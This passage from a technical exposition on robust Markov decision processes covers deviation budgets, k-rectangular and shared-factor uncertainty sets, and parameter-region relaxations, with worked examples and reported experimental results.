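The second version, which Mannor and colleagues call adaptive, limits the number of time steps at which the model can deviate. At each step, the planner sees the state and picks an action. Nature sees the action and either keeps the nominal parameters or uses one of its deviations to choose any member of Uₛ. The planner then learns whether nature used a deviation.

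With the same budget, neither version is always more pessimistic than the other. Suppose the system moves from s₀ to s₁ or s₂ with equal probability, a deviation in either state causes a loss of 10, and D = 1. In the fixed version, nature must choose one of the two states in advance, so the expected loss is 5. In the adaptive version, nature sees which state the system reaches and chooses the deviation there, so the loss is 10. But a state that deviates in the fixed version does so on every visit, perhaps 50 times in a run, while in the adaptive version each visit with a deviation counts separately against the budget.

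The adaptive problem is easy to solve because the past matters only through the current state and the number of deviations nature has left, d. Adding d to the state gives a game in which the two players move in turn with full information, and one can solve it backward from the end. Let vₜ(s, d) be the best guaranteed reward from step t on. With transition probabilities p and rewards r at step t, and d deviations left afterwards, action a is worth

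qₜ(s, d, a; p, r) = r(s, a) + Σ p(s′ | s, a) vₜ₊₁(s′, d).

Write p⁰ and r⁰ for the nominal parameters. If d ≥ 1, then

vₜ(s, d) = max over a of min { qₜ(s, d, a; p⁰, r⁰), min over (p, r) in Uₛ of qₜ(s, d − 1, a; p, r) }.

The first term in the braces is what the planner gets if nature does not deviate, and the second is what it gets if nature does. If d = 0, only the first term remains. Deviating now leaves nature a smaller budget for later, so nature may prefer to wait even when it could hurt the planner immediately.

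The algorithm runs as follows.

1. Set the value after the last step T to zero for every state and every d from 0 to D.
2. Go back one step. For each s, d and action, compute the nominal term and, if d ≥ 1, the deviation term, and keep the lower of the two.
3. Record the action with the highest result as the choice for (s, d), and the result as vₜ(s, d).
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until t = 1.

The running time is of order T·D·|S|·|A|·(|S| + M), where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions and M is the work needed to find the worst member of one Uₛ. The budget multiplies the running time of robust value iteration over the same number of steps by about D. A problem with 100 steps, 21 states and D = 11 needs 25,200 values, which a computer can calculate easily.

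As with state-action-rectangular sets, the planner gains nothing by randomizing. Some optimal policy is a deterministic function of the state s and the counter d, so it can prescribe different actions on different visits to the same state but needs no memory beyond d.

### A two-day delivery

A helicopter has two days to deliver a parcel and can make one attempt a day. The planner earns 1 if the parcel arrives, so the values below are probabilities of delivery. A sheltered route succeeds with probability 0.6 in any weather. A direct route succeeds with probability 0.9 in clear weather, but a storm lowers this to 0.4 on the first day and to 0 on the second, when the helicopter has less fuel to spare. The nominal model has no storms, and D = 1 allows at most one storm over the two days.

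The calculation starts with the second day, assuming that the first attempt failed. If the storm has already happened, d = 0 and the direct route is safe, so the value is 0.9. If nature can still cause the storm, the direct route is worth 0, so the planner takes the sheltered route, which is worth 0.6.

On the first day, d = 1. If the planner flies direct, the probability of delivery is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.96 if nature sends no storm and 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.94 if it does, so the direct route guarantees 0.94. On the sheltered route, a storm would not lower the chance of delivery, so nature saves it for later, and the route guarantees 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.84. The planner therefore flies direct. If that attempt fails, the planner flies direct again after a storm and takes the sheltered route after clear weather.

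With D = 2, flying direct on the first day guarantees only 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.76, and the planner does better by taking the sheltered route on both days. The table compares the optimal policies for D = 0, 1 and 2.

| Policy | No storm | Worst case with at most one storm | Worst case with at most two storms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct on both days (best for D = 0) | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Direct, then direct only after a storm (best for D = 1) | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.40 |
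| Sheltered on both days (best for D = 2) | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

If at most one storm can happen, planning for two lowers the guarantee from 0.94 to 0.84. Planning for one when two can happen is a worse mistake, because the policy is chosen as if the second day were safe after a first storm.

### Choosing the budget

Mannor and colleagues give a rule for choosing D when deviations occur independently. Let αₜ be the probability of a deviation at step t and m the sum of these probabilities, which is the expected number of deviations. With probability at least 1 − δ, the actual number is at most

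m + (L/3) (1 + √(1 + 18m/L)), where L = ln(1/δ).

The same formula applies to the fixed version, with states in place of steps.

Take 100 steps with a 5% chance of deviation at each, and ask for 95% confidence. Then m = 5 and L = ln 20 ≈ 3.00, and the bound is

5 + 0.999 × (1 + √31.04) ≈ 11.56.

The number of deviations is a whole number, so D = 11 is enough. A rectangular set would allow 100 deviations. The margin above the mean grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps, so the bound becomes a smaller fraction of the steps as the horizon grows. For 1,000 steps, the bound is 68.3, less than 7% of the steps.

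The formula is conservative. When every step has the same 5% chance of a deviation, the exact binomial distribution gives D = 9 for 95% confidence, and the number of deviations stays within 11 with a probability of about 99.6%. For short problems the formula can be useless. In the two-day delivery, with a 5% chance of a storm each day, it gives a limit of 2.36 storms, which excludes nothing, although the chance of two storms is only 0.25%. When the probabilities are known, an exact calculation is easy and better.

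Runs that exceed the budget weaken the guarantee only a little if they are rare. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, and the planner acts as if d = 0 once the budget is used up. Until the first excess deviation, the run matches one that the guarantee covers. From then on, the planner can lose at most the remaining rewards, so the expected total over 100 steps falls short of the guarantee by at most 100 times the probability of an excess. For D = 11, this bound is about 0.4.

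Independence matters more than the exact value of D. Storms that last several days, or a recession that hits every market at once, produce deviations in clusters, so a budget based on the formula would be too small. The rule also assumes that most steps follow the nominal model exactly. That is plausible for shocks such as storms and equipment failures, but not for estimation error, because nearly all estimates from limited data are slightly wrong, so almost every state would deviate.

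### Discounted budgets and partial deviations

A fixed limit of D deviations makes little sense over an infinite horizon. If each step has the same small chance of a deviation, the total eventually exceeds any D, yet a planner who has seen D deviations would trust the nominal model forever. Mannor and colleagues can still do the computation by keeping d in the state and solving an equation of the same form as the Bellman equation.

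Their alternative is to discount deviations as well as rewards. A deviation at step t has weight βᵗ⁻¹, where β is at most 1, and the total weight may not exceed a budget D. With β = 0.95 and D = 2, nature can deviate once every 14 steps forever, starting with the first, since the weights then add up to 1.95. The remaining budget, divided by the current step's weight, grows by a factor of 1/β per step, so it can take any value in a range, and the algorithm has to round it to a grid.

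To cover small errors, Mannor and colleagues also let nature deviate by a fraction. A change that goes a fraction α of the way from the nominal parameters to the edge of Uₛ costs α. In the delivery example, suppose bad weather can lower the first day's success probability to any value between 0.9 and 0.4. A value of 0.8 is one fifth of the way, so it costs 0.2. The rule for choosing D carries over, with αₜ now the average size of the deviation at step t. *Dynamic Capital Requirements* uses a similar device: 

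this 2024 paper on Markov decision processes limits the sum, over all steps, of the distances between the chosen and the nominal distributions, and carries the unspent amount along in the state.

Partial deviations can help nature considerably. In the delivery example with D = 1, suppose the planner flies direct on the first day and nature uses two thirds of its budget, so the first attempt succeeds with probability 0.567. The remaining third can lower the direct route's success probability on the second day from 0.9 to 0.6, no better than the sheltered route. The overall probability of delivery is then 0.567 + 0.433 × 0.6 ≈ 0.827, below the 0.84 from flying sheltered on both days. The planner's best guarantee therefore drops from 0.94 to 0.84, the same as with two full storms. A value of D that is reasonable for whole deviations may be far too cautious for partial ones.

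### The inventory simulation

Mannor and colleagues tested the adaptive method on a shop that sells one product for 100 days. The shop can hold up to 20 items, buys them for 5 each and sells them for 50. On a normal day, the number of customers follows a Poisson distribution with mean 10. Holding n items costs 2n² a day, and failing to serve n customers costs 7n². The deviation is a rush of 20 customers in one day.

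These costs make it expensive to stock too few or too many items. A shop that stocks 10 items pays 200 a day to hold them, but in a rush it leaves 10 customers unserved and pays a penalty of 700. Stocking 20 items avoids the penalty but costs 800 a day.

In the simulation, rushes occurred independently each day with a fixed probability. Mannor and colleagues tried three probabilities, with 100,000 simulated runs. They compared policies computed for different budgets with the optimal policy of a planner who takes the rushes into account. With a suitable budget, such as the expected number of rushes, the robust policy performed about as well as the optimal one. The policies for D = 0 and D = 100 did worse.

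The result supports the claim that an intermediate budget can avoid both extremes, but the test suits the method well. The simulated deviations are independent, obvious when they happen, and of the kind the planner expects. Setting D to the expected number of rushes requires knowing roughly how often they occur, and a planner who knows that could put the probability into an ordinary MDP. The budget is more useful when the frequency is known only within a range. The simulation measures average performance, and setting D to the expected number of deviations worked well for that. A planner who wants the 95% guarantee needs the larger D from the formula and will usually give up some average reward for it.

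### k-rectangular sets

The budget method works because one number summarizes everything about nature's past choices that affects its future options. *Robust MDPs with k-rectangular uncertainty* (Mannor, Mebel and Xu, 2016) generalizes this idea to other coupled uncertainty sets for which a short summary of past choices is enough.

Suppose the planner knows the transition probabilities out of some states. The conditional projection of the uncertainty set U onto a group of other states is the set of transition probabilities that are still possible for that group. This set can depend on which probabilities the planner has observed. U is k-rectangular if every group of states has at most k different conditional projections across all possible observations of other states.

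In a state-rectangular set, observations in one state don't rule out any transition models in another. Each group therefore has only one conditional projection, so k = 1. With a budget of K deviations, each group's conditional projection depends only on how many deviations are left. This number ranges from 0 to K, so k = K + 1.

Some sets without a budget also qualify. In the supply-chain example, suppose demand stays at one of its three levels throughout the run, and each level implies different transition probabilities in every state. All three models are possible before any observation, but only one is left once the planner knows the probabilities in one state. This gives one conditional projection before any observation and three possible ones after, so k = 4. If demand can instead take any value in an interval, each value leaves a different conditional projection, and no finite k is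 enough.

For a k-rectangular set, the planner adds to the state a label x for the conditional projection that currently applies. In Grand-Clément's presentation, the recursion for a finite horizon is

v(s, x) = max over a of inf over P(s) allowed by x of Σ P(s′ | s, a) [ r(s, a, s′) + v(s′, x′) ],

where x′ is the label that applies after nature has chosen P(s). Nature's current choice affects both the next state and its own later options. The enlarged problem has at most k copies of each original state, and within it nature's choices are rectangular, so the standard methods apply. As with the adaptive budget, nature's choices have to be consistent only along the path that the system actually takes. In the demand example, nature can still wait to see the first state before settling on a level.

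The construction assumes a finite horizon in which the system visits each state at most once. Treating the same state at different times as different states always ensures this. With an infinite horizon, doing so would create infinitely many states, and Grand-Clément considers it unclear how to extend the definition.

The number k can also be very large. Mannor and colleagues' class includes unions of state-rectangular sets, which arise when the planner has several candidate models, each with its own independent errors. The observations so far may fit any combination of the candidates, so l candidates can produce up to 2ˡ − 1 conditional projections. With 20 candidates, that could mean more than a million copies of each state.

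### Whether the planner can see a deviation

The main objection to both adaptive methods is that, to use the policy, the planner must know d or x, and therefore which transition probabilities nature used at each past step. In most robust MDPs, the planner sees only the states. Grand-Clément calls this extra requirement a significant departure from the usual model, and notes that a single transition proves a deviation only if it was impossible under the nominal probabilities. In the demand example, the method assumes that the firm knows the demand level for certain after one week, but a real firm sees only that week's orders, which may be compatible with all three levels.

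Mannor and colleagues answer that deviations can be recognized in two kinds of problem. In the first, an external signal accompanies the deviation. For example, a helicopter pilot can see a storm, and an investor knows when a market has crashed or a company has gone bankrupt. In the second, the nominal and deviating models rarely produce the same outcomes, as in the inventory problem. They propose counting every suspicious outcome as a deviation and giving nature one or two extra deviations to allow for false alarms.

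This works well in the paper's example. On a normal day, the mean is 10 customers and the probability of 20 or more is about 0.35%. Over 100 days, the chance of at least one false alarm is 29%, but the chance of more than two is only about 0.5%, so two extra deviations are nearly always enough.

It works less well when single outcomes reveal little. If a drug's success rate falls from 60% to 50%, the planner can't tell from one patient's result. Partial deviations make the problem worse because the planner has to know the exact size of changes that may be too small to notice.

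In the delivery example, such a mistake can lower the probability of delivery from 0.94 to 0.76. This happens when the planner follows the policy for D = 1 but fails to notice a storm on the first day. After a failed attempt, the planner then takes the sheltered route when the direct one would have been safe. A planner who knows that storms will go unnoticed can guarantee a probability of 0.91, whichever day the storm comes, by flying direct on the first day and, if that fails, flying direct again with probability 5/6.

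## States that share common factors or parameters

A deviation budget suits rare shocks better than estimation errors, which affect almost every state. Estimation errors are often related because the same few causes drive the transitions in many states. A patient's genes, for instance, influence the course of a disease at every stage. If the analyst knows how likely each cause is to act in each state, only the effects of the causes remain uncertain.

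A shared-factor set (r-rectangular in the literature, with r the number of factors) contains the transition models of the form

P(s′ | s, a) = Σ u(i | s, a) wᵢ(s′),

with the sum running over the factors i. Each factor wᵢ is an uncertain distribution over next states, and nature chooses it from its own set Wᵢ independently of the other factors. The weights u(i | s, a) are known and add up to 1 for each state and action. In effect, the system first draws a cause i with known probabilities and then draws the next state from wᵢ.

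Goyal and Grand-Clement take the model from a 2014 paper by Goh and colleagues on the cost-effectiveness of medical innovations. That paper showed how to find the worst case of a given policy but not how to find the best policy. A state-action-rectangular set is the special case with a separate factor for every state-action pair. If the factors could restrict each other, any uncertainty set would fit the formula, so the method's efficiency depends on the factors being independent.

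### Two causes and three states of health

Suppose a patient with a chronic disease is well, moderately ill or severely ill. In each period the disease flares up with a known probability that depends on the patient's state and on treatment. Treatment costs 0.6 per period, and the discount factor γ is 0.9.

| State | Reward per period | Flare risk without treatment | Flare risk with treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
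| Well | 10 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Moderately ill | 6 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Severely ill | 0 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

The two factors are the distributions of the next state after a quiet period and after a flare. In the order of the table, the nominal probabilities are (0.9, 0.1, 0) after a quiet period and (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) after a flare. Nature can move up to 0.1 of the probability in the first distribution and up to 0.2 in the second.

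Goyal and Grand-Clement's version of robust value iteration works as follows.

1. Start with any table of values v.
2. For each factor i, find the distribution in Wᵢ with the lowest expected value Σ wᵢ(s′) v(s′), and call this value βᵢ.
3. In each state, take the action with the highest r(s, a) + γ Σ u(i | s, a) βᵢ, and record the result as the new v(s).
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no value changes by more than ε(1 − γ)/(2γ), which puts the values within ε of the solution.

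In the example, nature always moves probability from "well" to "severely ill", which gives (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) after a quiet period and (0, 0.5, 0.5) after a flare. The values start at zero, reach 10, 6 and 0 after the first round and 16.7, 11.6 and 4.6 after the second, and converge to 71.5, 66.2 and 58.9.

At the solution, the next state is worth 69.7 on average after a quiet period and 62.6 after a flare, a difference of 7.14. Treating a well patient lowers the risk of a flare by 0.1, which is worth 0.9 × 0.1 × 7.14 ≈ 0.64, slightly more than the treatment costs. Under the nominal model, a flare reduces the next state's average value by less, so treatment is worth only 0.51. The nominal policy therefore leaves well patients untreated, while the robust policy treats everyone. The table gives the values for a patient who starts out well.

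| Policy | Nominal model | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Treat only ill patients | 85.2 | 71.2 |
| Treat all patients | 84.4 | 71.5 |

Each round takes two minimizations, one per factor, where a general state-action-rectangular set would need six. If the sets Wᵢ are polytopes, Goyal and Grand-Clement bound the total running time by a multiple of

r |S|³ log²(1/ε) + |S| |A| log(1/ε).

### Nature's decision process over factors

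The algorithm works because nature's problem is again an ordinary MDP, this time with the factors as its states. Fix a stationary policy π and suppose that cause i is acting. Nature chooses wᵢ, the system draws the next state s′ from it, and the planner acts there. The policy and the known weights then determine the probability of each cause in the following period. The worst-case value of the next state under cause i satisfies

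βᵢ = min over wᵢ in Wᵢ of Σ wᵢ(s′) π(a | s′) [ r(s′, a) + γ Σ u(j | s′, a) βⱼ ],

where the outer sum runs over next states and actions and the inner one over factors j. Since the factors are independent, nature can solve each of these small problems separately, just as it can minimize state by state over a state-rectangular set.

Once the planner knows the β's, each action has a fixed value, so mixing two actions can't beat taking the better one. So some optimal policy is deterministic. Goyal and Grand-Clement also prove that this policy is the ordinary optimal policy for the model in the set that nature picks against it. The crossing example therefore can't be a shared-factor set, because the planner there had to mix two actions with an irrational probability.

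As in ordinary MDPs, the robust policy is also uniformly optimal, and one deterministic policy stays optimal for all discount factors close enough to 1.

### The machine and health experiments

On two small problems, Goyal and Grand-Clement compared the optimal policy for the nominal model, the robust policy for a shared-factor set and the robust policy for a state-rectangular set. To find the factors, they approximated the nominal transition table by a product of two nonnegative matrices, one holding the factors and the other the weights. They then let each entry of a factor deviate by at most τ, and the absolute deviations in each factor could sum to at most √|S| τ. In the state-rectangular set, each transition probability could also deviate by at most τ, and the absolute deviations across all the actions in a state could sum to at most √(|S||A|) τ.

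The first problem concerns a machine that wears out over eight stages. The operator can repair it or do nothing, and two more states represent a normal repair and a long repair. The machine earns 20 per period until it reaches the last stage, where it earns nothing, and the discount factor is 0.8. Goyal and Grand-Clement scaled all results so that the nominal policy earns 100 under the nominal model. With τ = 0.09, that policy earns 90.0 in the worst case over the shared-factor set and 85.5 in the worst case over the state-rectangular set.

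The robust policy for the shared-factor set was the nominal policy at all three tested values of τ. The state-rectangular policy had to be randomized, and it raised the worst-case reward over its own set only from 85.5 to 86.6 while lowering the nominal reward to 97.8.

The second problem is closer to the example above. A patient is in one of five states of health or dead, and a doctor chooses a low, medium or high dose of a drug. Each period, a living patient yields a reward of 10 for a low dose, 8 for a medium dose or 6 for a high dose, and the discount factor is 0.95. Eight factors, plus one for death, reproduced the nominal table to within about 0.005 per entry. The table gives the results for τ = 0.09.

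| | Nominal policy | Shared-factor policy | State-rectangular policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward under the nominal model | 100 | 92.9 | 89.6 |
| Worst case over the shared-factor set | 35.6 | 36.6 | not reported |
| Worst case over the state-rectangular set | 31.5 | not reported | 38.7 |
| Average, perturbations built from factors | not reported | 91.3 | 87.3 |
| Average, independent perturbations | not reported | 73.8 | 64.9 |

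The shared-factor policy did better on average over 10,000 random models near the nominal one, in both problems, for every τ and both kinds of perturbation. Goyal and Grand-Clement conclude that the shared-factor set is less conservative.

The averages are weak evidence that robustness helps. In the machine problem, the shared-factor policy is the same as the nominal policy, so the comparison only shows that planning for the worst case worsened average performance. The comparison in the health problem does not include the nominal policy.

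The two sets also differ in size. The nominal policy takes one action in each state, so in the state-rectangular set nature can use the state's whole allowance on that action's transition probabilities. This allowance is √|A| times that of a factor, or about 1.7 times in the health problem. A policy that randomizes makes nature divide the allowance between actions, which may be why the best guarantee in the health problem is higher over the state-rectangular set (38.7) than over the shared-factor set (36.6). The lower guarantee also shows that the shared-factor set is not a subset of the state-rectangular set, since a subset's best guarantee would be at least as high.

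### Why the links often give no protection

In the patient example, nature moves probability from "well" to "severely ill" whatever the patient's current state. It would do the same if it could choose the factors separately for each state and action, so the links between states don't constrain it here, and the worst-case value would still be 71.5 without them.

In *Dynamic Programming—Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024) proved that this holds for every compact shared-factor set if the reward depends only on the current state and action. A factor then affects the Bellman update only through the expected value of the next state. The same distribution in Wᵢ minimizes this expected value for every current state and action, so nature does no worse by using one distribution everywhere. Every stationary policy therefore has the same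 worst-case value over the shared-factor set as over the set's state-action-rectangular extension.

In the 2026 lecture notes, Grand-Clément adds that the two sets have the same optimal stationary deterministic policies and that memory doesn't help the planner. The worst model for the extension is already in the shared-factor set, and no policy, even one that uses memory to learn about the factors, can do better against that model than the robust policy does.

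A second argument in the notes adds an intermediate state for each factor and splits every period into two steps. The system first moves from s to factor i with the known probability u(i | s, a), and then from factor i to the next state according to wᵢ. Each step has a discount factor of √γ, so a full period still has discount γ. Only the transitions out of the factor states are uncertain, and these are independent across factors, so the enlarged problem is state-action-rectangular. The patient example becomes an ordinary robust MDP with five states.

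The result applies to both of Goyal and Grand-Clement's experiments because the rewards depend only on the state and action. The differences between the two kinds of set must come from the amount and shape of the error each allows. A suitably chosen state-action-rectangular set could have produced every shared-factor figure.

### Rewards that depend on the next state

The argument fails if the reward depends on both the current and the next state. An intermediate state for factor i does not include s, so the reward for leaving it cannot be r(s, a, s′). In the Bellman update, such a reward makes some next states worse for the planner from one current state than from another, so the worst-case wᵢ can differ between current states.

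In this case, the links between states matter. In the earlier two-state example, where the reward is 1 whenever the system stays in its current state, both states share one unknown next-state distribution, so the uncertainty set has a single factor. That link raised the worst case from 0 to about 4.99. The example in which a single observation lets the planner beat every stationary policy also has one factor and the same kind of reward.

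Grand-Clément proves that computing the worst case is NP-hard even with one factor and a fixed policy, and credits ChatGPT with finding the proof. The proof uses the clique problem, which is to find the largest group of points in a network that are all joined to one another. Each point becomes a state, and the next state is always drawn from the same distribution p, which nature chooses. A move between two joined points earns 0, and any other move, including staying put, earns 1.

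To keep the reward low, nature has to put its probability on points that are all joined to one another, and spread it evenly so that the system seldom stays at the same point. If the largest such group is a triangle, nature gives each corner probability 1/3, so the system stays where it is a third of the time and the expected reward per period is 1/3. In general, by a theorem of Motzkin and Straus, the lowest expected reward per period is 1 divided by the size of the largest group. Any method that always computed the worst case would therefore also solve the clique problem.

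Rewriting the rewards sometimes avoids the difficulty. If a reward depends only on the state the system arrives in, the planner can count it one period later, divided by γ, as a reward for being in that state. A reward for changing state depends on both the old state and the new one. Adding the previous state to the description of the current one makes this reward depend on the state alone, but the new next-state distributions then differ between current states while still depending on the same wᵢ, so the factors of the enlarged model are no longer independent.

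Goyal and Grand-Clément's algorithm remains correct for the problem they pose, because their rewards depend only on the current state and action. Grand-Clément cautions that the claim that shared-factor sets are easy to solve depends on this condition.

### A smaller set from the same data

Grand-Clément and colleagues write that the equivalence "undermines the practical need for non-rectangular models", but they still consider such models relevant for quantifying uncertainty. Knowing that states share causes can help the analyst exclude implausible models, even if the links don't constrain nature any further once the uncertainty set is fixed.

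Suppose the clinic in the example has recorded 600 periods, 100 for each combination of state and treatment, and that doctors can tell a flare from a quiet period. An analyst who estimates each of the six next-state distributions separately has 100 observations for each. An analyst who uses the shared factors can expect 240 flares and 360 quiet periods. The standard error of a probability near 0.5 is then about 0.032 after a flare, compared with 0.05 from 100 observations. The smaller errors justify smaller sets Wᵢ and a higher guarantee. Dropping the links afterwards does not lower the guarantee, but an analyst who ignored them from the start would have a larger set.

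This gain depends on knowing the causes and their weights. In Goyal and Grand-Clement's experiments, both come from a numerical factorization of the nominal table. The factorization has several possible solutions, and their program finds only a local one, so the factors may not correspond to any real cause. The method also treats the weights as exact, although errors in the estimated table affect them.

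The worst case still equals that of the state-action-rectangular extension when the weights are uncertain, provided that the weights for each state and action can vary within their own compact set, independently of the other weights and of the factors. Nature first chooses the worst distribution for each factor, then gives as much weight as possible to the most damaging factors. In the patient example, it would raise each flare risk to the top of its range.

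In a mixed set, some states share factors and others have their own independent uncertainty. A clinic might use shared factors for patients at home and separate estimates for those in intensive care. Grand-Clément notes that if the uncertainty in intensive care is state-rectangular and rewards don't depend on the next state, the mixed set has the same worst-case values as its state-rectangular extension. The best policy may have to randomize in intensive care, as with any state-rectangular set.

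### Models with a few unknown parameters

The analyst often knows a formula for each transition probability but not the values of its parameters. In a parametric MDP, every transition probability is a polynomial in a few parameters θ. In an interval MDP, each probability has its own range, and nature chooses within the ranges separately for every state and action.

*Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2026) gives the example of a Mars rover that communicates over two unreliable satellite channels. At each position, the probability of a successful transmission is v₁θ₁ + v₂θ₂, where the channel reliabilities θ₁ and θ₂ are unknown and the coefficients v₁ and v₂ are known. Data from one position therefore contain information about all the others.

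Their method turns separate intervals into a joint region for the parameters.

1. Pool the observations of all transitions in different states that have exactly the same formula.
2. Compute a confidence interval for each distinct formula f, with a chance of error of at most δ divided by the number of formulas that contain unknown parameters.
3. Keep only the parameter values for which every formula lies within its interval. They form the region Θ.

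The chance that at least one interval misses its true probability is at most δ, so the true parameters lie in Θ with probability at least 1 − δ. The intervals alone give the same guarantee, but the region is tighter, without needing additional data, because it excludes combinations of probabilities that no single θ could produce.

In one of Schnitzer and colleagues' examples, two transitions in different states have probabilities θ and 1 − θ, and the data give the interval from 0.4 to 0.7 for each. The interval for 1 − θ implies that θ is between 0.3 and 0.6. Combining this with the interval for θ narrows the range for both probabilities to between 0.4 and 0.6.

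The region can also narrow the range of a formula even without data from states where the formula applies. If θ₁ lies between 0.6 and 0.7 and θ₂ between 0.2 and 0.3, their average must lie between 0.4 and 0.5, even if the rover has never visited a position where the average applies.

An empty region is evidence that the formulas are wrong, because it occurs with probability at most δ if they are right. When the region is empty, Schnitzer and colleagues fall back on the original intervals. Undoing the pooling as well would be safer, since pooling relies on the same formulas. A nonempty region doesn't confirm the formulas, because wide intervals are compatible with many wrong models.

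### Relaxing the parameter region

Finding the best policy is NP-hard in general when nature must choose one θ from the region and keep it throughout. Schnitzer and colleagues therefore enlarge the uncertainty set until robust value iteration works. Every enlarged set still contains the true model with probability at least 1 − δ, so the guarantee remains valid but may be lower than necessary.

The tightest of the three relaxations, which we can call the pairwise relaxation, lets nature choose a different θ from the region for each state-action pair. This is the state-action-rectangular extension of the coupled set. If the formulas are linear, the region is a polytope, and each update requires solving a linear program for every pair. The constraints stay the same, so the solver can start each program from its previous solution. With only two or three parameters, listing the region's corners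 once and checking them all at every update can be faster.

The formula-wise relaxation computes the lowest and highest value of each formula over the region and uses them as new intervals. This takes two linear programs per formula at the start, and every round after that is as fast as for an ordinary interval MDP. The new intervals are never wider than the original ones, but using them discards any remaining links between the probabilities of different next states.

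The parameter box bounds each parameter instead of each formula, so it usually needs far fewer linear programs, but it can lose much of the information in the data. If observations show that the average of θ₁ and θ₂ is exactly 1/2 but reveal nothing about either one alone, the box allows each to be anything from 0 to 1, so their average can be too. The resulting intervals can therefore be wider than those in the original data, but intersecting the two sets of intervals avoids this.

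For nonlinear formulas, the method replaces each product z = xy with four linear inequalities, called McCormick envelopes, which depend on the ranges of x and y. If both range from 0 to 1, the inequalities allow z to be anywhere between 0 and 0.5 at x = y = 0.5, where the true product is 0.25. If both range from 0.4 to 0.6, the inequalities restrict z at that point to between 0.24 and 0.26. The method therefore alternates between narrowing the ranges and recomputing the inequalities before it starts value iteration.

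All three relaxations use the links between states to estimate the transition probabilities, then ignore those links when planning. Ignoring them loses nothing when the states share factors and the rewards don't depend on the next state. It can lose something when the states share parameters, as a variation on the example with θ and 1 − θ shows.

A courier tries one mountain pass on the first day and, if it is closed, another on the second. A north wind closes the first pass and a south wind closes the second. Each day, independently, the wind is northerly with probability θ and southerly otherwise. The delivery fails if the wind is northerly on the first day and southerly on the second, which happens with probability θ(1 − θ).

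| Assumption about the two closure probabilities | Guaranteed chance of delivery |
|---|---|
| Each can be anything from 0.4 to 0.7 | 0.51 |
| Each can be anything from 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.64 |
| They are θ and 1 − θ, with one θ from 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.75 |

The joint region raises the guarantee from 0.51 to 0.64 by narrowing the intervals. Keeping the two passes linked through θ during planning would raise it to 0.75, because a value of θ that makes one pass more dangerous makes the other safer. If θ can change between the two days, 0.64 is the correct figure.

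### Measured gains and running times

Schnitzer and colleagues added the method to PRISM, a widely used program for verifying probabilistic models, and tested it on six kinds of problem in three sizes each. The models had two to six parameters and up to 1.7 million states. For each problem, they simulated 100,000 runs with randomly chosen actions and built all the uncertainty sets from the same data at 99.9% confidence. They computed the lowest and highest value that the truly optimal policy could have under each set.

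The table gives these bounds and the total running times for five of the problems. The value is the probability of success in the first two problems, expected money in the two betting games, and an expected cost in the engagement problem, whose worst case is therefore the upper bound. The original intervals already benefit from pooling.

| Problem (number of states) | Original intervals | Parameter box | Formula-wise relaxation | Pairwise relaxation |
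|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (294,458) | 0.628–0.920, 688 s | 0.550–0.928, 878 s | 0.754–0.850, 883 s | 0.769–0.838, 4,464 s |
| Mars rover (191,868) | 0–0.797, 92 s | 0.177–0.833, 137 s | 0.488–0.515, 115 s | over 2 hours |
| Betting game (93,825) | 17.5–263, 25 s | 56.5–65.5, 38 s | 56.5–65.5, 53 s | 56.5–65.5, 38 s |
| Customer engagement (19,994) | 39.1–45.4, 70 s | 24.0–687, 58 s | 41.3–43.8, 66 s | 41.3–43.8, 95 s |
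| Two parallel betting games (151,556) | 13–110, 21 s | 25.4–31.7, 666 s | over 2 hours | over 2 hours |

The formula-wise relaxation is usually the best compromise between the strength of the guarantee and computation time. For the rover, the original intervals give no guarantee of success, while the formula-wise ones guarantee a success probability of 0.488 and add 23 seconds of computation. In the aircraft problem, the pairwise relaxation raises the guarantee only from 0.754 to 0.769 and takes five times as long.

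The formula-wise relaxation becomes too slow on the parallel betting games, which have only three parameters but 185,209 distinct formulas and so require more than 370,000 linear programs. The parameter box finished in 11 minutes and gave roughly twice the guarantee of the original intervals. In the engagement problem, however, the parameter box raised the worst-case cost from 45.4 to 687.

In a second experiment, on smaller versions of the problems, each method used its current model to choose which actions to try. It recomputed the model whenever the number of visits to some state-action pair doubled, then followed the policy that would be best under the most favourable values the model allowed. The pairwise relaxation needed up to ten times fewer runs than the original intervals to certify the same performance, and the formula-wise relaxation did almost as well.

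Schnitzer and colleagues also tried confidence ellipsoids for the parameters in place of regions built from intervals. They report that the interval-based regions were consistently tighter, but their largest aircraft problem is an exception. On that problem, the formula-wise relaxation guaranteed 0.768 with an ellipsoid and 0.754 with intervals, though the ellipsoid increased the time to build the model from one minute to 28.

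In every test, the simulated system followed the formulas that the method assumed, so the results show the gain from correct formulas but not the effect of slightly wrong ones. The experiments also can't show how much a planner loses by dropping the links between states, because Schnitzer and colleagues did not solve the coupled problem itself. In the courier example, that loss is nearly as large as the gain from the better intervals.

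## Solving problems with one joint bound on the model's error

An analyst who has no formula linking the states may still be able to bound the total error in the transition model. Data often provide such a bound. When the analyst estimates the whole transition table by maximum likelihood, the confidence region is approximately an ellipsoid, so a large error in one row leaves less room for error in the others. *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets* (Li, Kuhn and Sutter, 2023) points out that for large samples this is the smallest possible confidence region.

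The simplest joint bound is a ball around the nominal model P̂,

U = { P : ‖P − P̂‖ₚ ≤ β, and every row of P sums to 1 },

where the norm covers all entries of the table at once. Besides the L1 norm, common choices are the L2 norm, which is ordinary Euclidean distance, and the L∞ norm, which is the largest single error. An L∞ bound limits each entry separately, so that set is rectangular. For any finite p, errors in different states draw on the same allowance β.

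### How nature divides its allowance

Suppose a courier firm sends 80% of its parcels through depot A and 20% through depot B. A missed connection costs 5 at A and 15 at B. Nature can raise the two probabilities of a missed connection by e₁ and e₂, with e₁² + e₂² ≤ 0.01. (Each increase also lowers the probability of making the connection, so in terms of the full table, β ≈ 0.141.) The extra cost per parcel is

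0.8 × 5 × e₁ + 0.2 × 15 × e₂ = 4e₁ + 3e₂.

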